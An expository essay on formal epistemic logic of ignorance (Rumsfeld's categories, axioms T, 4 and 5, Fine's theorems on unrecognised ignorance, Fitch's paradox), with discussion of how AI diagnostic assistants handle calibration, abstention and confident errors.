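# Formal models of what an agent knows and does not know, and how well AI systems recognise their own ignorance

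## What does it mean to know, or not to know, that you do not know?

Someone who does not know something may or may not be aware of not knowing it. Philosophers have discussed this distinction since Socrates, and logicians, economists and computer scientists have built formal models of it. The best-known statement of the distinction comes from Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense. At a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002, a reporter brought up reports that no evidence linked Iraq directly to terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are "known knowns", things we know we know, and "known unknowns", things we know we do not know. He added that there are also "unknown unknowns", which he described as "the ones we don't know we don't know" (CNN's *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002).

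American defence contractors were using the phrase by the late 1960s, long before the briefing. In his memoir *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a variant in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA. The two men sat on a commission on missile threats, whose members worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening.

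Rumsfeld named three categories, but two yes-or-no questions (do you know the thing, and do you know whether you know it?) give four combinations. Later writers set them out in a table:

| | Something you know | Something you do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **You know that this is so** | *Known known*: your own date of birth | *Known unknown*: what is inside a parcel you have not opened |
| **You do not know that this is so** | *Unknown known*: the words of a song you would swear you had forgotten, until the music starts | *Unknown unknown*: your dinner guest's nut allergy, which you never thought to ask about |

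The philosopher Slavoj Žižek added the "unknown knowns" in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture* (2004). He meant the disavowed beliefs behind American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A forgotten song is a much milder case. AI researchers also use the table. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) fills the cells according to whether a model has mastered a question and whether it answers or refuses.

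### Worlds an agent cannot rule out

The everyday labels do not define "know". Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, has an exact definition that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). By this definition, you know something if your information rules out every way it could be false.

Take a computer program that advises doctors, and a patient with a fever. Let p be the sentence "the patient has malaria", and ignore everything else. That leaves two possible worlds: w₁, where the patient has malaria, and w₂, where the patient does not. Suppose that w₁ is the actual world and that the assistant has seen no blood test. It cannot rule out w₂. It cannot rule out w₁ either, since correct information never excludes the truth. Logicians draw an arrow from a world to each world that the agent cannot rule out there, and they write wRw′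 when an arrow leads from w to w′. The knowledge operator K then has this truth condition:

Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

An arrow leads from w₁ to w₂, where p is false, so the assistant does not know that the patient has malaria. A reliable positive test would remove that arrow and make Kp true.

An agent *knows whether* p if it knows p or knows not-p. It is *ignorant whether* p, written Ip, if it knows neither:

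Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p

The formula needs its second half. If the assistant knows that the patient does not have malaria, it does not know p, because p is false, but nobody would call it ignorant on the point. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan, 2025) describes this "logical view" alongside two other philosophical accounts, one that equates ignorance of a proposition with not knowing it and another that equates it with lacking a true belief. On the last account, someone who guesses right and believes the guess is not ignorant.

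The arrows determine what the agent knows at every world, so K can be applied to itself, and KKp means that the agent knows that it knows p. Most of the debate is about three axioms for K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains how each corresponds to a condition on the arrows.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | What an agent knows is true | Kp → p | Every world has an arrow to itself |
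| 4 (positive introspection) | Whoever knows something knows that they know it | Kp → KKp | If arrows lead from w to w′ and from w′ to w″, one leads from w to w″ |
| 5 (negative introspection) | Whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If arrows lead from w to w′ and from w to w″, one leads from w′ to w″ |

Logicians build systems by choosing among these axioms. The system T has axiom T alone, S4 has T and 4, and S5 has T and 5, from which 4 follows. In S5 the arrows divide the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. All three systems also contain the principle that an agent who knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q. Together with a rule that the agent knows every logical truth, this principle makes the agent "logically omniscient", meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. No person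 or program comes close to this, and critics of epistemic logic object to this idealisation more than any other.

Hardly anyone disputes axiom T. Hintikka accepted axiom 4, but Timothy Williamson argued that it fails for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Axiom 5 is the most contested, because it implies that the agent has a complete overview of its own information. Hintikka rejected it, but computer scientists and game theorists often adopt it for idealised agents that draw every conclusion that logic allows.

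A small change to the malaria example shows how 5 can fail. Suppose the laboratory sends a message only when the blood is clear. At w₂ the message arrives, and the assistant knows that the patient does not have malaria. At w₁ nothing arrives, and the assistant draws no conclusion from the silence. So arrows lead from w₁ to both worlds, but from w₂ only to itself. At w₁ the assistant is ignorant whether the patient has malaria. Yet it cannot rule out w₂, and at w₂ it is not ignorant. At w₁, then, it does not know that it is ignorant:

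Ip ∧ ¬K(Ip)

The philosopher Kit Fine calls this "Rumsfeld ignorance"; a plainer name is unrecognised ignorance. The arrows here satisfy T and 4, so S4 allows it. S5 rules it out, because under axiom 5 an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proved that even in S4 nobody in this condition can know that they are in it. Rumsfeld's commission had complained that briefers read too much into silence. This assistant has the opposite fault, because it infers nothing from a silence that, given the laboratory's rule, was enough to determine the answer.

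### Degrees of belief

K is all or nothing. Suppose one assistant thinks malaria very unlikely and another thinks it almost certain. If neither can rule out the alternative, neither knows whether the patient has malaria, and the arrows are the same for both. Probability theory can represent the difference using a *credence*, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent spreads a total credence of 1 over the worlds it considers possible, and its credence in a sentence is the sum of its credences in the worlds where the sentence is true. The first assistant might have credence 0.02 in malaria and the second 0.98, and these credences call for different treatment.

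Credence also has no counterpart of axiom T, the principle that only truths can be known. An agent can give a falsehood credence 0.98, so credences can represent an agent who is wrong as well as one who is uninformed.

A credence may not always be available. *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, a paper on the logic of assertion, counts risks with known probabilities as known unknowns and associates Rumsfeld's unknown unknowns with "severe uncertainty", where no meaningful probability is available. It cites John Maynard Keynes, who contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war and said of the latter that "we simply do not know". The example seems an awkward fit, because Keynes knew that he did not know, so his ignorance about the war was a known unknown by the definitions above. An agent can lack a probability for something and still be aware of its ignorance.

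### Three meanings of "unknown unknown"

Researchers use the phrase for at least three conditions. The medical assistant can be in any of them while giving the same bad advice.

The assistant with the silent laboratory is in a state of *unrecognised ignorance*. It has the concept of malaria but lacks the information to settle the question, and it does not realise that the question is unsettled. This sense is the closest to Rumsfeld's wording. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026) also starts from it, defining an unknown unknown as a gap that the agent does not know exists. The paper soon moves towards a different idea, though, since the hard cases it describes are questions that the model cannot represent.

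Suppose instead that a virus nobody has yet described is causing the fever. The assistant has never conceived of the disease, a condition called *unawareness*. It cannot doubt that the patient has the disease, give the idea a low credence or order a test for it, because it cannot consider the idea at all. The two-world model cannot describe this either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard epistemic logic starts from a fixed list of basic sentences and assumes that the list is complete for the agent. Rumsfeld conflates the two conditions in the memoir. He defines unknown unknowns as gaps we don't know exist, but also writes of things of which we are "completely unaware", with the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the main example. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether the supposed Iraqi link was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld declined to say. By then it could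 not have been one in the sense of unawareness, because the reporters had just raised the possibility.

In machine learning, an "unknown unknown" is usually a confident error. For example, a diagnostic assistant considers both influenza and malaria and gives influenza a credence of 0.97, but the patient has malaria. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, define unknown unknowns as cases where a model is wrong with high confidence, and known unknowns as cases where it is wrong with low confidence. Both are mistakes, so a "known unknown" in this sense differs from a question that someone sensibly leaves open. In their example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

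The classifier's own scores are little help in finding such errors, so Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on an "oracle", such as a human labeller, who supplies the true answer for a limited number of cases. Their method groups cases with similar features and similar confidence, then sends the oracle more cases from the groups where errors have already turned up. This works only if the errors cluster, as white dogs do. If they were scattered at random, the method would do no better than checking cases at random.

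Confident error and unrecognised ignorance often occur together, but neither requires the other. A careful forecaster can give an event a 95% chance, knowing that it might not happen, and then see it fail to happen. The assistant with the silent laboratory can fail to recognise its ignorance without leaning towards either answer. Some formal models rule out the most familiar kind of confident error, in which someone wrongly believes that they know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Frans Voorbraak's 1993 result that if knowledge obeys axiom 5, beliefs are consistent, and whoever knows something also believes it, then anyone who believes that they know something does know it. A modeller who wants to allow this kind of error has to give up one of those assumptions.

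### When to answer, ask or stop

These distinctions matter most to an agent that has to act on its own view of what it knows. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the assistant's users, a wrong answer is worth −c, and passing the case to a doctor is worth 0. If the assistant has credence q in its best answer, then answering is worth q − c(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, c is 9 and the assistant should answer only when q is above 0.9. The rule works only as well as the assistant's credences match its actual success rate, a match known as calibration.

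An assistant also needs credences to decide what to ask. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that chooses follow-up questions for a patient by estimating how much each would reduce the entropy of its credences over the possible diagnoses. Entropy measures how spread out the credences are. Credences of 0.5 in each of two diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit, and credences of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If a question about recent travel would shift the credences from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, whichever way the patient answers, it would reduce the entropy by about half a bit. An irrelevant question, such as one about shoe size, would not reduce it at all. If no available question is worth the delay and the assistant has no answer that clears the threshold, it should stop and hand the case over.

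Each kind of unknown unknown disrupts this procedure at a different point. An assistant that has not noticed that the laboratory message is missing has no reason to look for it, but a routine check of what information has arrived would fix this. An unaware assistant may ask excellent questions and still reach the wrong diagnosis, because the questions only help it choose among the diseases on its list. Its credence in one of them may rise to 0.99 while the patient has a disease that is not on the list. Someone has to extend the list, or the assistant has to allow for the list being incomplete. With confident error, the assistant's credence in the wrong answer already meets the threshold, so more caution helps only if it raises the threshold above that credence.

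Most medical question sets for AI assume that the right answer is always among the options. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, stay highly confident and fail to abstain when the clinical evidence is insufficient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests for the same fault by removing either the correct option or the clinical details from an exam question and adding an option that says the answer is not listed or the information is insufficient. When models answer in their own words, they earn credit for acknowledging the gap, expressing suitable uncertainty or asking the user a clarifying question. These tests record only what a model does, so when a model picks a diagnosis anyway, they do not show whether it missed the gap or registered it and answered regardless.

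## Do the four categories cover every case?

When a model names a diagnosis on insufficient evidence, the case is a known unknown or an unknown unknown, depending on whether the model recognised the gap. A short argument shows that every such case fits one of the four categories in the table, but whether all four can contain cases depends on the axioms one accepts for knowledge.

Write Wp for "the agent knows whether p", which is the opposite of Ip:

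Wp = Kp ∨ K¬p = ¬Ip

The table's columns separate Wp from Ip, and its rows separate agents that know which of these two states they are in from agents that do not. Since nobody knows a falsehood, an agent in the left column knows its state if KWp holds, and an agent in the right column knows its state if KIp holds. By the law of excluded middle, each condition either holds or fails, so for any sentence p in the model, the agent is in exactly one cell. Possibilities that the agent has never conceived of need a different kind of model. K alone defines the cells, so an "unknown unknown" in this table is unrecognised ignorance, and confident error has no cell of its own.

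### Which cells can have occupants

S4 has no unknown knowns, because it includes positive introspection (axiom 4). Suppose an agent knows whether p because it knows p. By axiom 4 it knows that it knows p, so it also knows that it knows whether p. The same reasoning applies if it knows not-p.

Negative introspection (axiom 5) rules out unknown unknowns. An agent that is ignorant whether p knows neither p nor not-p. By axiom 5, it knows that it doesn't know either, so it knows that it is ignorant. Positive introspection (axiom 4) rules out unknown knowns. Both axioms hold in S5, so only known knowns and known unknowns remain.

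Fine also considers a system called S4M, which has the opposite effect, making all ignorance unrecognised. It adds to S4 the axiom ¬K¬Kp ∨ ¬K¬K¬p, which says that the agent either cannot rule out that it knows p or cannot rule out that it knows not-p. An agent that knew it was ignorant of whether p is true would have ruled out both. This makes S4M an odd logic for everyday knowledge, since, as Fine points out, people often know that they do not know whether it is raining in London. S4M has been used more in the study of vagueness, where the operator K means "definitely" instead of "knows".

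The table below gives a small model for each cell. Every world also has an arrow to itself, and the agent is at w₁.

| Cell | In symbols | Small model | T | S4 | S5 | S4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Wp ∧ KWp | w₁ alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known unknown | Ip ∧ KIp | Arrows both ways between w₁ and w₂; p only at w₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unknown unknown | Ip ∧ ¬KIp | Arrow from w₁ to w₂ but not back; p only at w₁ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
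| Unknown known | Wp ∧ ¬KWp | Arrows from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, but not from w₁ to w₃; p at w₁ and w₂ only | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Cells that can have occupants** | | | **4** | **3** | **2** | **2** |

The unknown unknown has the same model as the silent laboratory. San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, uses two worlds arranged in the same way for a much older worry. At w₁ you are a brain in a vat, fed the experiences of an ordinary life, and at w₂ you really are living that life. Suppose that people living ordinary lives know that they are not in vats, and that you are aware of this general fact. If you are in a vat, you do not know that you are living an ordinary life, because it is false. If you knew that you did not know it, you could reason that an ordinary person would know, and that you must therefore be in a vat. But a brain in a vat is supposed to be unable to find that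 out, so axiom 5 fails. The argument will not persuade a sceptic, who denies that anyone knows they are not in a vat, but San reports a near-unanimous consensus against axiom 5 among philosophers, including most of those who defend axiom 4.

The table stops after two questions, but one could also ask whether the agent knows whether it is ignorant of its ignorance, and so on. Fine considers an infinite series of such claims: the agent is ignorant whether p, it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p, and so on. The first two claims are enough to determine the cell. Both are false for a known known, only the first is true for a known unknown, only the second is true for an unknown known, and both are true for an unknown unknown.

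Fine proves that only three patterns are possible for the whole series in S4. The agent is not ignorant at all, or it is knowingly ignorant (the first claim is true and the rest are false), or it is ignorant at every order. This is because an S4 agent can never know that it has failed to recognise its own ignorance, so second-order ignorance implies third-order ignorance, and so on up. The three patterns match the three cells that S4 allows, so further questions would not distinguish any more cases.

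Fine shows that in T, by contrast, any pattern of ignorance across orders is consistent, even one in which the agent is ignorant at exactly the prime-numbered orders. For someone who rejects axiom 4, the four cells still cover every case, but they are only the first two steps of an infinite classification.

### Knowing without knowing that you know

Unknown knowns are possible only if axiom 4 can fail, and Timothy Williamson gave the best-known argument that it does. San illustrates the argument with a distant tree that is 100 inches tall. You can see that it is not 102 inches tall, but your eyesight is not good enough to rule out 101. If it were 101 inches tall, you could not rule out 102.

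These three heights form the chain in the table. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be worlds where the tree is 100, 101 and 102 inches tall, and let p be "the tree is shorter than 102 inches". At w₁ you know p, because you can rule out every world except w₁ and w₂, and p is true at both. At w₂ you do not know whether p is true. Since you cannot rule out w₂ when you are at w₁, you know p there without knowing that you know it.

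This shows that an unknown known is consistent. Williamson's argument is meant to show that observers like you and me really have them. It relies on a margin-for-error principle: if you know that the tree is not n inches tall, then it is not n − 1 inches tall either, because at that height you could not have ruled out n. Suppose you understand your own eyesight well enough to know this principle. Now add axiom 4:

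1. You know that the tree is not 102 inches tall.
2. By axiom 4, you know that you know this.
3. You also know that if you know this, the tree is not 101 inches tall. Putting the two together, you know that it is not 101 inches tall.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 one inch lower, you know that it is not 100 inches tall.

But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody knows a falsehood. Something has to go, and Williamson gives up axiom 4.

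One could instead blame step 3, which assumes that you draw the consequences of what you know. Real people often fail to do that, but here you need to draw only two easy consequences, so this does not seem a promising way out. A defender of axiom 4 does better to deny that you know the margin-for-error principle at every height, since the contradiction depends on your knowing the principle, not just on its being true. A more technical reply is to change the rule for evaluating K, as Bonnay and Égré did, so that axiom 4 holds even when the arrows form a non-transitive chain (described in Aucher 2014, *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*). You can then keep the picture of the tree without getting an unknown known from it.

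There are also positive arguments for axiom 4. Hintikka held that claiming to know something commits you to standing by it whatever else you learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded from this that you still know p in every situation compatible with your knowledge, which is what KKp means.

A newer argument against unknown knowns starts from how odd it sounds to say "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." The oddity would make sense if people should assert only what they know and nobody could know such a thing. San replies that this supports at most a weaker principle, that someone who knows p cannot rule out knowing that they know it. An agent could satisfy that principle and still have unknown knowns.

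Some philosophers also argue that a form of positive introspection best explains how people reach common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. San's example shows how coordination can depend on common knowledge. Members of a bomb squad at separate terminals must all enter the same code, and the bomb goes off if only some of them do. They all enter the code if headquarters sends it over an open channel, but they all hold back if each of them gets it privately and assumes that nobody else did. In the second case, every one of them knows the code, but they don't have common knowledge of it.

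San proves that two seemingly modest claims together imply axioms 4 and 5 in full. The first is that whoever knows something *could* know that they know it, and the second is that whoever does not know something *could* know that they do not. Accepting them would leave both contested cells empty, so anyone who believes in unrecognised ignorance has to reject at least one. The first claim does not imply axiom 4 by itself, but a version of the tree argument counts against it if the observer knows the margin-for-error principle, knows that they know it, and so on to a high enough order.

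Much of this dispute is about what knowledge requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* contrasts internalists with externalists. Internalists think knowledge needs good reasons, and that you can tell by reflection whether your reasons are good. Externalists such as Alvin Goldman think it is enough for a reliable process to have produced the belief, even if you cannot check that process. Internalists tend to accept axiom 4, and externalists tend not to. An externalist can say that an assistant that reads X-rays very reliably, but has no record of its own accuracy, knows what an X-ray shows without knowing that it knows. An internalist would probably say that the assistant does not yet know what the X-ray shows.

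A person who remembers a song's words only when the music starts differs from the person looking at the tree, because they already have all the information but cannot get at it. The person looking at the tree lacks precise information, and no reminder would supply it. K does not capture this difference, because it counts everything that follows from an agent's information as known. The nearest formal distinction is between explicit knowledge and implicit knowledge, which, as Aucher explains, includes the logical consequences of what is explicit. If K stands for implicit knowledge, a person can satisfy axiom 4 and still be unable to recall a song, so describing that failure takes a second operator for what the person can bring to mind. Žižek's disavowed beliefs are even less like the tree case, since beliefs can be false, and false beliefs are not knowledge of any kind.

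### Where false beliefs go

The table records whether an agent knows something, but not what the agent believes when it does not know. *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic* (Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri, 2023) adds a belief operator B and proves that ignorance whether p always takes one of three forms. If the patient has malaria, an assistant that does not know this may believe that the patient does not have it, believe that the patient does have it without this amounting to knowledge, or have no belief either way. All three cases belong in the right-hand column, though they would lead to very different treatment.

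A false belief can be either an unknown unknown or a known unknown. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that the patient has influenza and also believes that it knows this. If its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe that it does not know. Knowing something requires believing it, so the assistant does not know that it does not know, and its error is an unknown unknown. But the assistant might hold the same false belief while knowing that it is only a belief. Aldini and colleagues call this attitude Socratic, and it makes the influenza question a known unknown. The careful forecaster whose 95% prediction fails is in much the same position.

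Voorbraak showed that negative introspection rules out errors of the first sort. With one more assumption, it rules out false belief altogether. The argument uses four principles that each look reasonable: negative introspection for knowledge, consistent beliefs, the principle that whoever knows p believes p, and the principle that whoever believes p believes that they know p.

1. Bp, by assumption.
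2. BKp, because whoever believes p believes that they know p.
3. ¬B¬Kp, because the agent's beliefs are consistent.
4. ¬K¬Kp, because the agent believes whatever it knows.
5. Kp, because by negative introspection an agent that did not know p would know that it did not.

So every belief is knowledge, and since an agent can know only truths, every belief is true. An agent that always knew what it did not know could therefore never be confidently wrong. Kraus and Lehmann stated this result in 1986, and van der Hoek later showed that it requires all four principles, so dropping any one avoids it. Halpern found a narrower fix, which applies "whoever knows p believes p" only to sentences that do not mention knowledge or belief. This blocks step 4, which applies the principle to a sentence about what the agent knows.

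Aucher gives an example that counts against negative introspection (axiom 5). A professor is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday, but it is on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, because it is not. By axiom 5, she must then know that she does not know it, which is hard to reconcile with her certainty.

The fourth principle is also an obvious one to question, because whether it holds depends on what "believe" means. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) contrasts "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure" with the belief that nothing can travel faster than light. The speaker would naturally claim to know only in the second case. The principle comes from Wolfgang Lenzen, who thought there are several concepts of belief, each with its own logic. It suits the strong kind, which he called being convinced.

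Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, uses this strong kind, keeps the last three principles and drops negative introspection for knowledge. His agents do, however, always know what they believe and what they do not believe. It follows that believing p is the same as being unable to rule out that you know p:

Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp

Steps 1 to 4 above prove this from left to right. For the other direction, suppose the agent did not believe p. Then it would know that it did not believe p, and since knowledge implies belief, it could work out that it did not know p.

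The resulting logic of knowledge, S4.2, lies between S4 and S5. It adds to S4 the condition that if arrows lead from one world to two others, some world can be reached from both. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (Gamboa Guzman and Rozier, 2024) gives a computer-checked proof that the axioms of S4.2 yield exactly the sentences that hold in every model of this kind. The silent laboratory meets the condition, so S4.2 allows unrecognised ignorance and has the same three cells as S4.

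But under Stalnaker's equivalence, unrecognised ignorance always comes with a conviction. An agent with unrecognised ignorance cannot rule out that it knows whether p. So it cannot rule out that it knows p, or it cannot rule out that it knows not-p, and by the equivalence it is then convinced of one or the other. The assistant in the silent laboratory, which leans neither way, could not exist, because it would notice that it had no opinion and conclude that it did not know. This seems to credit the assistant with too much self-knowledge. Software can easily lack an opinion without anything in it checking for one, and people too can have no view on a question and never notice. For such agents, the doubtful assumption is that they always know when they lack a belief.

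### What counts as ignorance

Which cell a case belongs in also depends on how one defines ignorance. The definition behind the table is not knowing whether p, and a simpler one is not knowing p. These two can differ only when p is false, because nobody can know not-p when p is true. A third definition, lacking a true belief, differs from both when someone's belief is true only by luck.

Edmund Gettier described such a case in 1963, and Aucher retells it. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers from this that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and well supported, yet most people would say he does not know it.

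On the table's definition, Smith is ignorant, and since he thinks he knows, he does not know that he is ignorant, so his conclusion is an unknown unknown. If we replace "knows" with "truly believes" in both questions, the conclusion becomes a known known, because Smith truly believes it and truly believes that he does. This moves it to the diagonally opposite cell, although nothing about Smith or the world has changed.

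Stalnaker's logic can represent cases like this. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a model with three worlds, where p is true at w₁ and w₃ but false at w₂. Arrows lead from w₁ to both other worlds and from w₂ to w₃. At w₁ the agent cannot rule out w₃, where it would know p, so by the equivalence it believes p. This belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because the agent also cannot rule out w₂, where p is false.

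The two questions behind the table can use different notions of knowing. Fan interprets them with two sets of arrows, one contained in the other, so that one question can concern knowledge and the other something weaker, such as belief. When both questions use the same arrows, unrecognised ignorance can be defined using the ignorance operator alone, as Ip ∧ (IIp ∨ I(p → Ip)). Fan proves that no such definition works when the arrows may differ, so unrecognised ignorance then needs its own operator and axioms.

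## Can an agent know that its own ignorance has gone unnoticed?

The assistant in the silent laboratory cannot know that its ignorance about malaria is unrecognised. If it knew "I am ignorant about this, and I don't know that I am", it would know that it was ignorant, so the second half of the sentence would be false. Fine built on this observation in several theorems about unknown unknowns, in the sense of unrecognised ignorance.

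### The proof, step by step

The assistant's condition fits two descriptions. Unrecognised ignorance, Ip ∧ ¬KIp, means that the agent is ignorant whether p but does not know that it is. *Second-order ignorance*, IIp, means that the agent is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p. Written out, IIp is ¬KIp ∧ ¬K¬Ip, which does not by itself settle whether the agent is ignorant whether p. Fine shows that in S4 the two descriptions are equivalent, and that no agent can know that either is true of it.

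1. *Second-order ignorance implies ignorance.* Suppose the agent is not ignorant whether p, because it knows p. By axiom 4 it knows that it knows p, so it knows that it is not ignorant. It therefore has no second-order ignorance. The same reasoning applies if it knows not-p.
2. *Second-order ignorance implies unrecognised ignorance.* By step 1 the agent is ignorant whether p, and by the definition of IIp it does not know that it is.
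3. *Unrecognised ignorance implies second-order ignorance.* The agent does not know that it is ignorant. It does not know that it is *not* ignorant either, because that is false, and by axiom T nobody knows a falsehood.
4. *No agent knows that it has unrecognised ignorance.* Suppose K(Ip ∧ ¬KIp). Whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves, so KIp. But by axiom T whatever the agent knows is true, so ¬KIp, which is a contradiction.
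5. *No agent knows that it has second-order ignorance.* If it did, it could infer from step 2 that it had unrecognised ignorance, and step 4 rules that out.

Step 1 uses axiom 4, so steps 2 and 5 depend on it too. Step 4 needs only axiom T and the principle about conjunctions. So someone who rejects axiom 4 because of the tree argument still has to accept that nobody can know of their own unrecognised ignorance.

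The theorem describes an agent's information at a single moment, so the agent can still learn more later. A phone call from the laboratory, for example, would end the assistant's ignorance. Fine's description of second-order ignorance as "a black hole from which there is no epistemic escape" therefore seems too dramatic.

### A list of everything you know

Fine explains why the result is surprising by imagining a list of every proposition you know. By positive introspection, you know that you know each one. Nothing seems to stop you from also knowing that the list is complete. You could then look up any proposition and, if it was missing, know that you did not know it, so you could recognise all your ignorance.

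The theorem shows that this cannot always work, and the malaria example shows why. When no message arrives, the assistant's list contains neither "the patient has malaria" nor "the patient does not have malaria". If the message had arrived, the list would have been longer. To know that the short list is complete, the assistant would have to rule out the world where the message arrived. That would leave only the world with malaria, so the assistant would know that the patient has malaria. The list would then be incomplete, because it does not contain that fact.

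A more modest check can work for a single question. Aldini and colleagues prove that if an agent knows it believes neither p nor not-p, it also knows that it is ignorant whether p, because knowledge requires belief. An assistant that checked for an opinion about malaria and could tell it had none would recognise its ignorance.

### What Fine adds to Fitch

Step 4 is a special case of a result that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Fitch proved that nobody can know a truth of the form "q, and I do not know that q":

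1. K(q ∧ ¬Kq), by assumption.
2. Kq ∧ K¬Kq, because whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves.
3. Kq ∧ ¬Kq, by axiom T, which is a contradiction.

Replacing q with Ip gives Fine's step 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch got the argument from an anonymous referee in 1945, and scholars discovered in 2005 that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

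The proof is famous for its consequence when K means "someone knows at some time". Suppose nobody ever knows a certain truth q. Then "q, and nobody ever knows it" is also true, and nobody could ever know this second truth. So if every truth could be known, every truth would in fact be known by someone at some time. This is a serious problem for theories that say every truth can be known, and philosophers still disagree about whether the proof contains a mistake.

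Fitch's sentence is partly about the world and partly about the agent. A state is *purely mental* if we can describe it without using p outside the scope of K, and Fine asks which purely mental states are unknowable. Second-order ignorance is one of them, and Fine proves that in S4 it is the weakest, meaning that all the others imply it.

The proof relies on three conditions that an S4 agent always recognises when it is in them: knowing p, knowing not-p, and knowing that it is ignorant whether p. Each condition settles every purely mental claim about p, so any such claim compatible with a condition is true whenever the agent is in it, and the agent knows the claim. An unknowable claim must therefore be incompatible with all three conditions, so it can be true only when the agent has second-order ignorance.

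No unknowable claim that is partly about the world is the weakest, in the sense of following from all the others. Nobody can know "p, and I do not know that p", or "not-p, and I do not know that not-p", so a weakest unknowable claim would have to follow from each of these. But anything that follows from each of them also follows from the agent not knowing whether p. Since an agent can know that it does not know whether p, it could know the supposedly unknowable claim too.

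### Knowing that it happens somewhere

An agent might hope to know that it has unrecognised ignorance about something in a given field, even if it cannot say what. An agent can sometimes know that one of two things is true when it could not know either by itself. For example, Aldini and colleagues show that nobody can know that a particular belief of theirs is false, and nobody can know that it is true but falls short of knowledge. Yet someone who knows that they believe p, and knows that they do not know it, can know that one or the other is true.

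Unrecognised ignorance does not work this way in S4. Fine represents a subject matter as a finite set of propositions, such as one for each candidate who might win a seat in the US Senate. Suppose you knew that you had second-order ignorance about at least one of a hundred candidates. Whatever you know is true, so you would have such ignorance about a particular candidate, say Elizabeth Warren. You therefore could not rule out a world where you know whether Warren wins.

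In that world, by axiom 4, you would know that you had no second-order ignorance about Warren, and you would still know that you had it about some candidate. That candidate would have to be one of the other ninety-nine. The same reasoning eliminates another candidate, and after a hundred rounds none are left. Fine proves similar results for second-order ignorance about every candidate at once, and for ignorance of whether you are ignorant about the subject as a whole.

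This argument works only if the list of propositions is finite. It fails, for example, in an infinite sequence of worlds w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, where each world has arrows to itself and to every later world, and pₙ is true only at wₙ. At wₙ the agent is ignorant of whether pₙ is true. But it cannot rule out being at wₙ₊₁, where it would know that pₙ is false, so its ignorance is unrecognised. Because this happens at every world, with a different proposition each time, the agent knows that it has unrecognised ignorance about at least one of the propositions, though it cannot know which.

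### Giving up the assumptions

If axiom 4 fails, an agent can know that it has second-order ignorance. Suppose you have bet that a distant tree is exactly 100 or exactly 103 inches tall. The tree cannot be taller than 103 inches, and you can never rule out by sight a height one inch above the true one. Let p be "I win the bet".

| True height | Heights you cannot rule out | Do you win? | Ignorant whether you win? | Ignorant whether you are ignorant? |
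|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, 101 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 101 | 101, 102 | No | No, you know you lose | Yes |
| 102 | 102, 103 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 103 | 103 | Yes | No, you know you win | No |

If the tree is 100 inches tall, you cannot rule out 100 or 101. You have second-order ignorance at both heights, so you know that you have it. Fine proves that in system T an agent can know that it has second-order ignorance, know that it knows this, and so on without end. This is possible only if the agent sometimes knows something without knowing that it knows it.

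But you still do not know that you have unrecognised ignorance. If the tree were 101 inches tall, you would know that you had lost but not know that you knew it, which is an unknown known. You can tell only that you have either unrecognised ignorance or an unknown known.

The parts of Fine's result that need axiom 4 are therefore most secure for idealised agents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka defended the axiom only for a very strong concept of knowledge, which may differ from the everyday one. Some philosophers have tried to defend it using accounts of knowledge based on what is normal, but *Higher order ignorance inside the margins* (Carter, 2018) argues that we should expect counterexamples on those accounts too.

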